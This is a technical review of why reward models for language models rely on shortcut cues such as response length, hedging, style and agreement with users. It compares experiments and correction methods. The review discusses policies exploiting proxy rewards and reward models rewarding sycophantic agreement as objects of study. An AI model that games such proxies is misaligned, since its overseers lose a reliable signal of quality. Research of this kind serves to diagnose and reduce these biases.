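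The last column of the table gives the share of training prompts that had to be proxy-only before the policy earned a high reward on new proxy-only prompts.

| Target cue | Proxy cue | Target (bits) | Proxy (bits) | Proxy ÷ target | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Dash at the start | 907 | 171 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| Rating above six | The word "review" | 207 | 117 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
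| "Film" instead of "movie" | Prefix starts with "A" | 174 | 113 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Dollar sign, after any hash sign | Hash sign | 127 | 169 | 1.33 | None |
| Dollar sign, before any hash sign | Hash sign | 107 | 169 | 1.58 | None |
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 159 | 897 | 5.64 | None |

Extractability predicts this order. The first and last rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same two cues with the roles swapped. The policy adopted the dash without any proxy-only prompts when it was the target, and kept following it until the evidence against it was overwhelming when it was the proxy. Both cues are trivial to program, so description length in ordinary code does little to explain this difference. Sensitivity can explain it, since adding a single space turns an even count into an odd one. The comparison therefore can't separate extractability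 from a preference for low sensitivity.

The 0.5 in the first row probably overstates what the policy learned. At that share, half of the training prompts have only the proxy, a quarter have both cues and a quarter have neither. Only prompts with both cues call for positive text, so a policy that always writes negative text is right on three quarters of them. Cruz and colleagues saw the reward on prompts with both cues fall sharply, and suggest that the policy learned to act as if the target were never present. It had apparently stopped using the dash without learning to count spaces. They discarded runs that earned a low reward on prompts with neither cue, but an always-negative policy would pass that check.

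Results on target-only prompts, which never appeared in training, were mixed. Training on more proxy-only prompts improved these results only in the task with ratings. In most of the other tasks, the policy may have treated each of the three kinds of training prompt as a separate case or learned a different cue. A high reward on proxy-only prompts is therefore weak evidence that a policy has adopted the target.

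Cruz and colleagues found similar patterns when they used a larger GPT-2, when they rewarded toxicity instead of sentiment, and when they trained a 15-million-parameter transformer from scratch to continue strings of digits. For the larger GPT-2, though, they reused the smaller model's code lengths.

The experiment resembles RLHF in that a pretrained language model learns from the scores of another network. But the competing cues were in the prompt, while length and style are properties of the response. The sentiment classifier was also fixed, and the scripted rule always followed the target, so no reward model had to learn which cue to use. The experiment therefore shows which cue a policy uses to earn a correct reward. Lovering and colleagues' experiments with supervised classifiers bear more directly on how the reward itself goes wrong.

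### Making a cue larger

The experiments on language models compared cues that differ in many ways. Hermann and colleagues used artificial data so that they could change a cue's amplitude and nothing else. They trained small networks on 3,200 examples with two correlated cues. One cue was right 90 percent of the time. They varied how often the other was right and gave it a larger amplitude.

When both cues were right 90 percent of the time, the networks favoured the larger one. If the difference in amplitude was big enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. When Hermann and colleagues studied depth, they used a larger cue that had 64 times the amplitude of the other and was right 85 percent of the time. Given how closely the two cues were correlated, the best classifier would give the smaller, more reliable cue about 2.5 times as much weight as the larger one. The networks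 relied too heavily on the larger cue, and adding layers increased this bias. A network with only linear units was nearly unbiased, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to create a bias. Passing the more predictive cue through more nonlinear transformations also increased the bias.

The effect carried over to images. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, an image classifier favoured whichever shape covered more pixels, even when the colour of the smaller shape was more predictive. Hermann and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. As they made the background more predictive, the classifier's accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy.

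In the simplest version of the artificial data, a linear readout of the input can recover either cue exactly, whatever its amplitude, and ordinary programs for the two cues are about the same length. Linear decodability and program length therefore can't explain why the networks prefer the larger cue. A larger cue is also learned in fewer steps and probably takes fewer bits to transmit, so the experiment supports amplitude, extractability and learning speed without distinguishing between them. It models preference data better than the language experiments do in one respect, because even the better cue is sometimes wrong.

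### When more data changes the cue

The two-part formula makes a more specific prediction than the other notions, since it gives the number of training examples at which a network should switch cues. Marty and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones. The digit's shape was the target, and its colour was a simple proxy. A small watermark at the edge of the image, taken from a bank of random patterns, was a complicated but more reliable proxy.

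They estimated how many bits each rule takes to describe by training the network on data in which only one cue predicted the label. The estimate is the total extra loss on new examples before the network has fully learned the cue. They then trained new networks on datasets of different sizes and shuffled one cue at a time across the test images to measure how much accuracy depended on it.

With little data, networks relied on colour. As the data grew, they switched to the digit's shape. In a second experiment, networks relied on shape with a moderate amount of data and switched to the watermarks once they had enough examples. Networks switched from colour to shape with less data when the colour was less reliable, and needed more data to switch from shape to watermarks when the bank of watermarks was larger. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 and were close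 to equal.

This is impressive support for the trade-off between a rule's complexity and the errors it avoids. It is not evidence that the length of a rule written as an ordinary program matters, because Marty and colleagues measured complexity with the same kind of network whose behaviour they were predicting. A rule was "simple" if that network needed few examples to learn it. Their description length is therefore almost the same as the extractability that Lovering and colleagues measured, except that the network had no pretraining. The number of watermarks changes both the length of an ordinary program and the number of examples needed, so the watermark experiment can't separate the two.

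### Parities

Parity tasks do separate them. Paren trained networks on strings of d bits, where the label depends on whether a hidden half of the bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Paren controlled predictivity by randomly flipping some labels and availability by changing d.

A parity rule has a very short description. With 18 input bits, there are 48,620 ways to choose the nine that matter, so specifying them takes about 16 bits. Without the rule, each label takes one bit to record. If the rest of the program takes 200 bits, the rule therefore becomes the shorter description once it correctly predicts more than about 216 labels. If networks preferred short programs in this sense, a few hundred examples would be plenty. A small GPT-style transformer's test accuracy on the 18-bit task was far worse than this predicts.

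| Training examples | 10,000 training steps (%) | Steps in proportion to the data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 53.7 | 49.4 |
| 8,000 | 75.7 | 70.5 |
| 24,000 | 54.9 | 61.0 |
| 80,000 | 50.1 | 100 |
| New random draws at every step | 50.0 | Not tested |

(The two settings are identical at 8,000 examples, so the difference in that row gives an idea of the random variation.)

With a fixed number of steps, the transformer did best with 8,000 examples and got worse with more. Its accuracy on the training examples also fell as the dataset grew, so it was learning too slowly to fit them. When Paren allowed more steps for larger datasets, 80,000 examples were enough for a perfect score. Learning speed is a better predictor here than two-part coding, which accounts for the number of examples but not for how long the network trains.

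The setup in the last row resembles how developers train reward models, with a single pass through the data. After 10,000 steps, the transformer had seen about 2.6 million randomly drawn examples and still performed no better than chance. A large dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn a hard cue in one pass. A pretrained reward model starts with far more useful representations, though, so it wouldn't necessarily need millions of labels to learn about quality.

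Paren also set two parities against each other. One had eight bits and was right 85 percent of the time, while the other varied in size and reliability. With at least 80,000 examples, both the transformer and a plain fully connected network learned to use the best available cue in every case. This agrees with the prediction that enough data overcomes a difference in availability, at least when the network can learn both cues.

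In another test, Paren combined five easy cues, each right 60 percent of the time, with one perfect cue. With 8,000 examples, both networks generally failed to use the perfect cue once it had ten or more bits. But when the easy cues had only two bits each, the networks didn't fail until the perfect cue had 14 bits. Gradient starvation would suggest the opposite, since the easiest cues should slow learning of the perfect cue the most. However, shorter easy cues also leave fewer irrelevant bits in the input, which makes the relevant ones easier to find, and the design can't separate these effects.

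In these experiments, the transformer was less sensitive than the fully connected network to label errors but more sensitive to the size of the parity. The transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters and was trained with different settings, so architecture may not be the only reason. If pretrained reward models behave like the transformer, the difficulty of recognising quality may be a bigger obstacle than label noise.

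Increasing d also makes a parity more sensitive, so slow learning and a preference for low sensitivity both fit Paren's results. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, studied sensitivity more directly. They calculated each label from a clean string of bits, flipped some of the bits at random, and trained networks on the noisy strings. They tested the networks on clean strings.

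Transformers did well when the label was the majority or parity of a few bits, where the best way to predict from noisy inputs is to apply the rule itself. On one majority task, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs. Transformers usually failed on randomly chosen functions of a few bits, although their accuracy on noisy inputs was close to the best possible.

A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose the label is 1 only when three particular bits are all 1, and noise then flips each bit a quarter of the time. When the noisy bits are 111, the original bits were also 111 only 42 percent of the time (0.75³). The best predictor under this noise is therefore a rule with zero sensitivity that outputs 0 for every input. It is right 87.5 percent of the time but misses every true 1 in clean data.

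Peters and colleagues attribute the failures to both this effect and the transformer's preference for low sensitivity. The effect can arise without any bias in the network. A reward model that sometimes misreads the steps of a proof could show a similar effect. A rule that depends on every step would often give the wrong answer, while a rule based on length would be almost unaffected. Relying partly on length would then be the best use of unreliable information, as in the earlier example of a model that recognises the better response only 80 percent of the time.

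### Common cues and different optimisers

Lim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about cues that are merely common. In the simplest case they analyse, the examples form clusters whose centres are at right angles to one another. A linear network trained to the lowest squared error then gives each cluster's direction a weight of

π‖μ‖ / (σ² + π‖μ‖²),

where π is the cluster's share of the examples, ‖μ‖ is the distance of its centre from zero and σ² is the variance within clusters. Suppose two clusters that fit the shortcut hold 45 percent of the examples each, two that contradict it hold 5 percent each, and every centre is at a distance of 1. If σ² is 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.048, so the common clusters have more than six times as much influence. If σ² is 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.980, and the imbalance almost disappears.

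Hermann and colleagues found linear networks nearly unbiased, but they were measuring excess reliance on a cue. The network in this formula prefers the common clusters because fitting them removes more of the error. It has found the best linear fit to its data, so this preference is not excess reliance compared with other linear rules. Calling a common cue "available" because of this preference partly counts its predictivity twice.

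Lim and colleagues found similar results in nonlinear networks. They divided the output of a small image network into kernel patterns and checked which parts of an image affected each one. The patterns with the largest eigenvalues responded to the background in photographs of birds, and to the edges of the face when the task was to identify blonde hair. In these datasets, though, the shortcut usually agreed with the label in training. Most were designed so that it agreed in about 95 percent of examples. Length agrees with the label in only 56 to 63 percent of preference pairs, so a reward model's training data favour the shortcut much less.

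All of these notions leave out the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the network. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) varied only the optimiser in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. They added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, whose position revealed the correct label, and trained the same kind of network with two optimisers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard simple method, learns strong cues before weak ones. Muon, a newer method that developers have adopted for some large language models, tends to learn cues at similar rates.

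When the test pictures paired a digit with the wrong pixel, the network trained with SGD more often followed the digit, and the one trained with Muon more often followed the pixel. But when the pixel was bright enough, the network trained with Muon was better than the one trained with SGD at recognising digits without the pixel. Measures of the cues or the untrained network alone can't predict these differences, because both were the same for the two optimisers. Learning speed can predict them, as can a code length measured with the optimiser used for training.

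### From clean labels to preference data

None of these experiments combines a pretrained language model with labels as noisy as human preferences. Lovering et al. and Cruz et al. used pretrained models, but the target cue always predicted the label or reward correctly. Hermann et al. and Paren used labels that even the best cue could get wrong, but they mostly trained networks from scratch.

The missing combination matters because the results with clean labels, taken literally, predict very little length bias. In Lovering and colleagues' study, all four pretrained models learned the target in all 20 tasks when half of the training examples contradicted the proxy. In WebGPT, 44 percent of the pairs contradict a preference for length, which is nearly as much evidence, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely.

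Label noise probably explains part of the difference, because random errors are more common among the pairs where the shorter response is preferred. Training for only one pass through the data may explain some of the rest, if the model learns quality slowly.

The biggest difference between these experiments and reward modelling may be the target cue. Lovering and colleagues kept a task in their main analysis only if the model could learn each cue on its own with at least 90 percent accuracy, and quality would often fail that test. A small language model may be unable to tell a correct proof from a wrong one however many examples it sees. Extractability then predicts that the model will keep using length to the extent that length predicts the labels. But difficulty judging quality can't explain why a reward model would use length more than the labels justify.

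## Which notion fits what is known of reward models' training and internals?

Studies of real reward models indicate that two of the six notions, the length of an ordinary program and a preference for low sensitivity, cannot account for all the cues that reward models adopt. Extractability fits the observations best, but partly because it has been tested so little. Nobody seems to have measured it in the language models on which developers build reward models.

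### Margins over the course of training

Singhal and colleagues wanted to know why length bias persisted on RLCD after they had balanced the labels. They trained reward models for five passes through the data and recorded each training pair's margin, which is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. They averaged each pair's margins from the last four passes, leaving out the first to reduce noise. Then they grouped the pairs by average margin and calculated how often the preferred response in each group was the longer one.

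Most pairs had an average margin close to zero, and their margins hardly changed between passes. Among the rest, the margin followed length closely. The preferred response was usually longer when the margin was large and positive, and usually shorter when it was large and negative, meaning the model was confidently wrong. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, where almost all of the policy's gain came from length.

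Any model that gives enough weight to length would produce this pattern. If a model scored responses by length alone, the margin would be positive only when the winner was longer. The analysis therefore confirms the bias but can't show which cue the model learned first, especially since it leaves out the first training pass, often the only one developers make.

The near-zero margins are evidence against gradient starvation, which requires large margins. Most pairs never reached a large margin, so they kept contributing gradient throughout training, yet the network still didn't learn to separate the two responses. Label errors may have made the gradients from different pairs conflict, the two responses may have had nearly identical representations, or the network may have had no usable representation of what made one response better.

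Singhal and colleagues lean towards the last explanation and describe length bias as a symptom of reward models failing to learn clear features from most of their data. A comparison of the datasets supports this explanation. On Stack and RLCD, the pairs whose margins varied most during training tended to have positive margins, so the models were learning something correct about them. WebGPT did not show this tendency, and its reward model had the strongest correlation with length.

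They also suspected that a small set of easy pairs was teaching the models to use length. When they retrained the models on about half of the data, selecting pairs on which the models had low confidence, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack. But it fell only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD, so on those datasets the models could learn the bias without the easy pairs.

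The direction of the bias came from the labels. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on judgements of which response was less harmful, and its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, perhaps because a brief refusal is often harmless. All six notions concern how easily a model can use length, and none predicts whether longer responses will score higher or lower.

### Learning a rule and memorising its exceptions

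Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated what reward models learn as a general rule from what they remember about particular pairs. They trained 25 reward models on different samples of the same data, so that each pair was in the training set of 20 models and absent from that of the other five. A pair's counterfactual memorisation is

average P(correct label | pair seen in training) − average P(correct label | pair not seen).

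A pair that fits a general rule scores near zero, because models get it right without having seen it. A pair that models get right only after seeing it scores close to 1.

They did this for two datasets. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs, with responses from 21 language models. Community Alignment has about 137,000 pairs, and all its responses come from one model. They described each pair by 84 features of its responses, along with information about the users, and trained a small network to predict the two averages and their difference. They then estimated how much each group of features mattered using Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features behind it. The table gives the average size of the contributions for PRISM.

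| Group of features | Pairs seen in training | Unseen pairs | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each response | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| How strongly the user preferred the winner | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Length and complexity mattered more than twice as much for unseen pairs as for seen ones. On unseen pairs, the reward models did better when the preferred response was longer or more complex. When it was shorter or simpler, they tended to get the pair right only if they had trained on it. In a separate analysis, the most heavily memorised pairs often had very brief preferred responses, sometimes a single word. For Community Alignment, length and complexity also contributed more on unseen pairs (0.20) than on seen ones (0.10).

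Verhoeven and colleagues describe this as overgeneralising the length rule, but a model that used length exactly as much as the labels justify would show the same pattern. On WebGPT, the best length bonus gives the correct label a probability of 55.7 percent when the longer response won and 44.3 percent when it lost. If training on a pair raises that probability to 95 percent in either case, memorisation is 39 points for pairs that follow the rule and 51 for the exceptions. A short rule with a list of exceptions also looks like the two-part code behind description length, but any model that learns to use length, for whatever reason, and then overfits will have the same structure.

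Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained their models for three passes over the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one. The extra passes lowered it from 65 to 63 percent on PRISM and from 72 to 69 percent on Community Alignment. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new pass, a sign that the models had retained information about individual pairs. A developer who stops after one pass would probably get a model that has learned the length rule but memorised few of the exceptions.

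The identity of the responding model was the strongest determinant of memorisation on PRISM. The reward models never saw the responding models' names, so they could only have inferred identity from the text. A program that recognises 21 language models by their prose would be long, so this is evidence against ordinary program length as the relevant notion of simplicity. The analysis included length and complexity as separate features, so the effect of identity is unlikely to be only an effect of length.

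It may partly be another name for quality, however. The reward models ranked the 21 models in much the same order as users did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.81, and a perfect judge of quality would do so too. But a perfect judge would also notice when a usually good model wrote the worse response. The reward models did much worse on such pairs if they had not seen them in training, which suggests that they relied on the general style of the better models. (Some of these labels may be errors or matters of taste, which no judge could predict.)

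Sycophancy contributed almost nothing in either dataset. One of its three features was accepting the user's framing without question, and accuracy on unseen pairs was lower when only the preferred response did this. If the models had learned to reward this behaviour, accuracy should have been higher. A small language model annotated these features, so the evidence is weak, but it does not support the idea that reward models readily learn to favour agreement from such data.

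When Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM analysis with a base model of 3 billion parameters instead of 1 billion, the same groups of features mattered most. The larger model memorised slightly more and was hardly better on unseen pairs.

### Scores taken before training

If availability depends on the base model, it should be measurable before reward training begins. Results from *DynaCF* appear to contradict this. The method edits surface properties of the preferred response, such as formatting and tone, while trying to preserve its content, then gives less weight to pairs whose margins change a lot under these edits. In experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, recalculating these sensitivity scores throughout training raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 69.0 to 73.1 percent, while calculating them only once, before training, lowered it to 66.4 percent.

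*DynaCF* attributes the failure to the untrained model, which has not yet formed the habits the scores are meant to detect. But scores calculated once after a short warm-up also lowered accuracy, to 67.7 percent, so the problem may be that the scores go out of date.

A more basic reason for caution is that the score layer of a new reward model usually starts with random weights, so a change in the margin before training shows how an arbitrary readout responds to an edit. Extractability and linear decodability don't depend on that readout, because the researcher trains a separate probe on the model's representations. The result shows that a model's reliance on surface cues changes during training, but it doesn't test whether those two measures could predict how much the trained model relies on those cues.

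### Reading a cue and removing it

The internals of trained reward models provide evidence about linear decodability. Fein and colleagues took the final-layer activations h of five reward models and found a direction for each bias. They averaged the activations for examples with the cue, subtracted the average for examples without it, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction p. They then removed that direction from the activations:

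h′ = h − (p · h) p.

Since the score is r = w · h + b, the new score is

r′ = r − (w · p)(p · h).

Removing the cue's direction (p) affects the score only if the score layer (w) uses it, meaning w · p is not zero, and is harmless only if the direction carries little else of value. Suppose the score layer points along a direction that represents quality. If the cue's direction is at right angles to it, removing the cue leaves the effect of quality intact. If the two directions have a dot product of 0.8, removing the cue also removes 64 percent of the effect of quality. A probe might read the cue perfectly in both cases, so a cue that can be read can't always be safely removed.

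Fein and colleagues divide biases into two classes by whether a simple correction reduces them. They class the biases for length, hedging and answer position (favouring an option because of its place in a list) as low-complexity, because removing one direction, or a few in the case of position, generally reduced them without much loss of accuracy. User agreement and model style are classed as high-complexity because they resist this kind of correction.

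The test for user agreement took questions that a reward model had answered correctly and added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models then favoured the user's answer between 24 and 63 percent of the time. Removing the direction for agreement often reduced this, but it also made the models less likely to follow correct suggestions. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B followed wrong suggestions fell from 36.5 to 16.0 percent. On questions it would otherwise have got wrong, the rate at which it followed correct suggestions fell from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. The direction evidently carried information about agreement that affected the score, but a user's suggestion is also useful evidence when the model doesn't know the answer.

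As a further check, Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate two kinds of example, removed the direction it found, and trained a second classifier on what remained. They measured separation by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, which is 0.5 at chance. If one direction holds all the linear information about a cue, the second AUC should be close to 0.5. The table gives the range across the five reward models.

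| Examples to separate | AUC before removal | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose or concise correct answer | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged or plain answer | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Answer position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Agreement with a wrong or a correct suggestion | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

Fein and colleagues see these results as independent support for their two classes. The results fit the classes well for hedging and position, but not for style. After one direction was removed, the AUC for style was about 0.54 or lower in four of the five models, much the same as for hedging. Length, supposedly a simple bias, kept the most information, with an AUC of 0.77 in the smallest Skywork model. The case for the two classes therefore rests mainly on how removing a direction changes the rewards.

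In the row for user agreement, both kinds of example agree with the user but differ in whether the user is right, so the classifier in effect has to tell correct answers from wrong ones rather than detect agreement. It does this much less well than it separates verbose answers from concise ones, as linear decodability would predict if length is easier for reward models to use than correctness. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the verbose answers were nearly three times as long as the concise ones, while the wrong answers were meant to be plausible. The classifier also had to separate answers across many questions, whereas a reward model only has to rank answers to the same question.

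Across the five models, decodability is a poor guide to reliance on length. DeBERTa favoured padded solutions most strongly but had the lowest AUC for length (0.84). The four newer models had AUCs of almost exactly 1, yet padding made them less likely to choose the correct solution. Decodability is a better guide to the penalty for hedging. DeBERTa had both the lowest AUC and the smallest penalty, and the smallest Skywork model had an AUC of 1.00 and the largest penalty.

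All of these measurements come from already trained reward models, some of which were trained on data designed to prevent a preference for length. Hermann and Lampinen's notion of linear decodability concerns the representations before training. Reward training may have strengthened or weakened any of these directions, so the measurements are relevant to the notion but don't properly test it.

### What the base model contributes

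Both extractability and linear decodability predict that the choice of base model affects what a reward model learns. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found a clear effect on values in ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. Each model scored every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based one scored variants of "Love" highest.

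Across 27 positive versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and ability relatively high, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships relatively high. The pattern reversed on 27 negative versions, such as one asking for the worst thing ever. Before any reward training, the base models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they assigned to these words.

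Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. Over two passes through 77,000 pairs of Skywork data, the difference in values between the Llama and Gemma models was largest at the start, narrowed early and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, after roughly 50,000 pairs. In other runs, more data made the final difference smaller, and about 100,000 pairs largely removed it. Even that much data did not close the gap between these models and ones built on Qwen.

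These experiments tested values, not length or style, but one result suggests that base models may also pass on a taste for formatting. To find which tokens most distinguish two language models, Christian and colleagues calculated

½ (p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is the probability that Gemma gives a token and q is the probability that Llama gives it. The first factor prevents tokens that neither model would write from dominating the result. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score, at 0.50. The lowest score, −0.51, belonged not to "Love" (−0.39) but to the pair of asterisks that marks bold type. Gemma was evidently much more likely to put its answer in bold. If reward models inherit this tendency as they inherit values, those built on Gemma should give more credit for bold type than those built on Llama and trained on the same data.

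Two pairs of reward models already allow a rough comparison of the biases that Fein and colleagues measured. AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B share a base model but had different developers and training data. Skywork-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B share a training procedure but have different base models.

| Measure | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of padding on maths accuracy (points) | −25.0 | −7.5 | −13.9 |
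| Followed the user's wrong suggestion (%) | 58.3 | 30.8 | 23.7 |
| Correlation of reward with the style of Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Correlation of favoured confidence label with correctness | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

In the first three rows, changing the training made more difference than changing the base. The effect of padding, for example, differed by 17.5 points between the two models with the same base, but by only 6.4 points between the two Skywork models. The Qwen-based model favoured the style of Llama-3.1-8B (0.17) more than that of its own base, Qwen3-8B (0.06). Only the results for confidence labels depended more on the base than on the training.

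Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the two base models may represent length and agreement about equally well. But the comparison shows no sign that reward models inherit length bias from their base models as strongly as Christian and colleagues found that they inherit values. One possible reason is that preference data contain a great deal of evidence about length but very little about how to rank values such as freedom and love.

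### The notions one by one

**Description length** in an ordinary programming language explains biases towards length and lists but not the rest. Recognising a language model's style takes a long program, and so does deciding whether a response shares the user's opinion. But the bias towards agreement is weaker evidence against this notion than it seems. In the test by Fein and colleagues, the user names an answer and the response repeats it, so a few lines of code could detect agreement by comparing the two strings. The difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models is stronger evidence against the notion, because a program has the same length whatever the base model.

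Marty and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring description length with the network itself. They predict that more data weakens simple shortcuts, which broadly agrees with the shrinking difference in values. But a trade-off between complexity and amount of data doesn't explain why that difference stopped shrinking partway through a training run, while the model was still seeing new pairs.

**Low sensitivity.** A preference for low sensitivity to small edits could contribute to length bias, but it doesn't explain why reward models also adopt cues that a single small edit can change. For example, they penalise a short hedge at the start of an answer.

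Linear decodability broadly fits what is known of reward models' internals, since length and hedging are easier to decode than correctness. It doesn't fit the five models in detail, and nobody has compared how decodable these cues are in the base models with the reward models' later behaviour.

If amplitude means the number of tokens that carry a cue, the effect of a short hedge is a problem for this notion too. If it means distance in the model's representation, the notion remains plausible. In Xie and colleagues' formula, pairs with similar representations produce small updates, which could explain why so many margins stayed near zero in Singhal and colleagues' experiments. Comparing each pair's margin with the distance between its two representations would test this.

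Learning speed matters because developers usually stop training after one pass over the data. The memorisation results fit a model that learns the length rule early and the exceptions later, but they come from models at the end of training, so they don't show the order of learning. Leng and colleagues also found that reward models favour high confidence scores, which learning speed can't easily explain because preference data rarely contain such scores.

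**Extractability** accounts best for the whole range of cues. A pretrained language model probably represents who is speaking, how sure they are and whether they agree, all in a form that a probe can learn from a few examples. Extractability also allows for differences between base models. Without measurements, however, one could call almost any cue that a reward model uses extractable after the fact. Extractability also doesn't explain how large a bonus the reward model learns to give a cue, so it doesn't explain excess reliance by itself.

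### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published study that measures how extractable length and quality are in a reward model's base and then relates the result to the model's reliance on each cue, although a limited search may have missed one. The methods already exist, and a suitable experiment could have five steps:

1. Choose about ten base models from different families, and collect pairs of maths solutions in which length and correctness vary independently.
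2. Before any reward training, record each base model's activations for both solutions. Use the code of Voita and Titov to measure how many bits it takes to transmit which solution is longer and, separately, which one is correct.
3. Generate preference labels with known properties. For example, correctness could decide the label, with a quarter of labels flipped at random, and the training pairs could be chosen so that the longer solution wins 60 percent of the time.
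4. Train a reward model from each base on the same labels, with one pass through the data and several random seeds.
5. Measure the bonus that each reward model gives to length on new pairs in which the longer solution is wrong, and compare it with the bonus that the labels justify.

With labels of this kind, a model that judges correctness imperfectly should give longer answers some bonus. To find out how much, the experimenters could fit the best predictor they can from the base model's representations and measure its length bonus. Any bonus above that would be excess reliance on length.

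If extractability is the right notion, excess reliance on length should be greatest in the base models for which correctness takes many more bits to extract than length, whereas under ordinary program length the base model should make no difference. With ten base models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so detecting a weaker one would require more base models.

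The size of the probe is unlikely to change the result. In one of Voita and Titov's comparisons, reducing the probe's hidden layers from 500 units to 50 shortened the code for parts of speech only from 170,000 to 166,000 bits. The code for random tags grew from 313,000 to 416,000 bits, so the smaller probe widened the gap between the two.

A correlation across base models would leave other explanations open, since a base that represents correctness well is probably better in many other ways. A stronger test would start from copies of a single base. Experimenters could train one copy to count words and another to find mistakes in solutions, check that the code lengths had changed as intended, and then give both copies the same reward training. To separate extractability from learning speed, they could also repeat the reward training with a different optimiser, which would change how quickly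 the network learns each cue but not the code lengths measured in the base model.

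## What happens when one cue is removed or penalised?

Most methods for making a reward model rely less on a particular cue succeed, but the corrected model rarely becomes much better at recognising quality. Some corrections produce the opposite bias, and in one experiment a length penalty left the policy overconfident and less accurate.

Each correction also tests which cues a reward model relies on, because a model that can no longer use length might turn to quality or to another proxy. But the network can learn something new only if the correction is made during training. Correcting a finished reward model removes a cue from the score and leaves only what the model had already learned.

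### Corrections during training

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs designed to penalise a cue. To make these pairs, they took training pairs in which neither response had the cue and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They mixed the new pairs with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena. On average, the retrained models disagreed with the human majority 32.5 percent of the time, down from 39.4 percent. Their scores on RewardBench, a general accuracy test for reward models, hardly changed.

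After retraining, the models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection. Before retraining, the models favoured structure about as much as people did and sycophancy less, so training them against either cue moved them away from human judgement.

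The design of the new pairs makes overcorrection likely. The rejected response was already worse before GPT-4o added the cue, so a model can fit the labels either by scoring quality or by penalising the cue. Adding similar pairs in which the better response has the cue would stop the cue from predicting the label.

*DynaCF* keeps the original labels but gives less weight to pairs whose margins change under surface edits to the preferred response. Each pair's weight is

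max(0.1, 1 − s),

where s is the average change in the reward margin, plus a penalty if edited versions score below the rejected response. If the edits move the margin by 0.4 and no edited version falls below the rejected response, the pair keeps 60 percent of its weight.

This raised accuracy on the Hard split of RM-Bench, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, from 41.3 to 50.0 percent for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 49.8 to 54.4 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model. On the Normal split, where the styles match, accuracy rose by 3.8 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger. The smaller model may therefore have become better at judging content as well as less biased, but the larger model's gain on this split could easily be chance.

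Some of the gain may come from giving less weight to bad labels. The penalty applies whenever an edited response scores below the rejected one, even if the original response did too. The method therefore also reduces the weight of pairs that the model got wrong before the edit, and some of those will have faulty labels.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) describes ODIN, a 2024 method that adds output heads to the reward model to separate length from the rest of the reward. Developers can then leave out the length score when they train a policy. But formatting and confident wording can still affect the remaining score.

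### Corrections to a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues used maths solutions to find a length direction in each reward model's activations, then checked whether removing it also worked on other text. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, removing the direction reduced the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and response length from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy across all five reward models fell slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

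The correction also helped a little when the reward models chose the best of 64 answers. Average accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, and on AlpacaEval, four of the five models chose answers with a higher length-adjusted win rate. Such small gains suggest that removing the preference for length does not make the models much better at judging quality. However, most of the five models had little preference for length before the correction, so the averages are weak evidence of how much DeBERTa gained.

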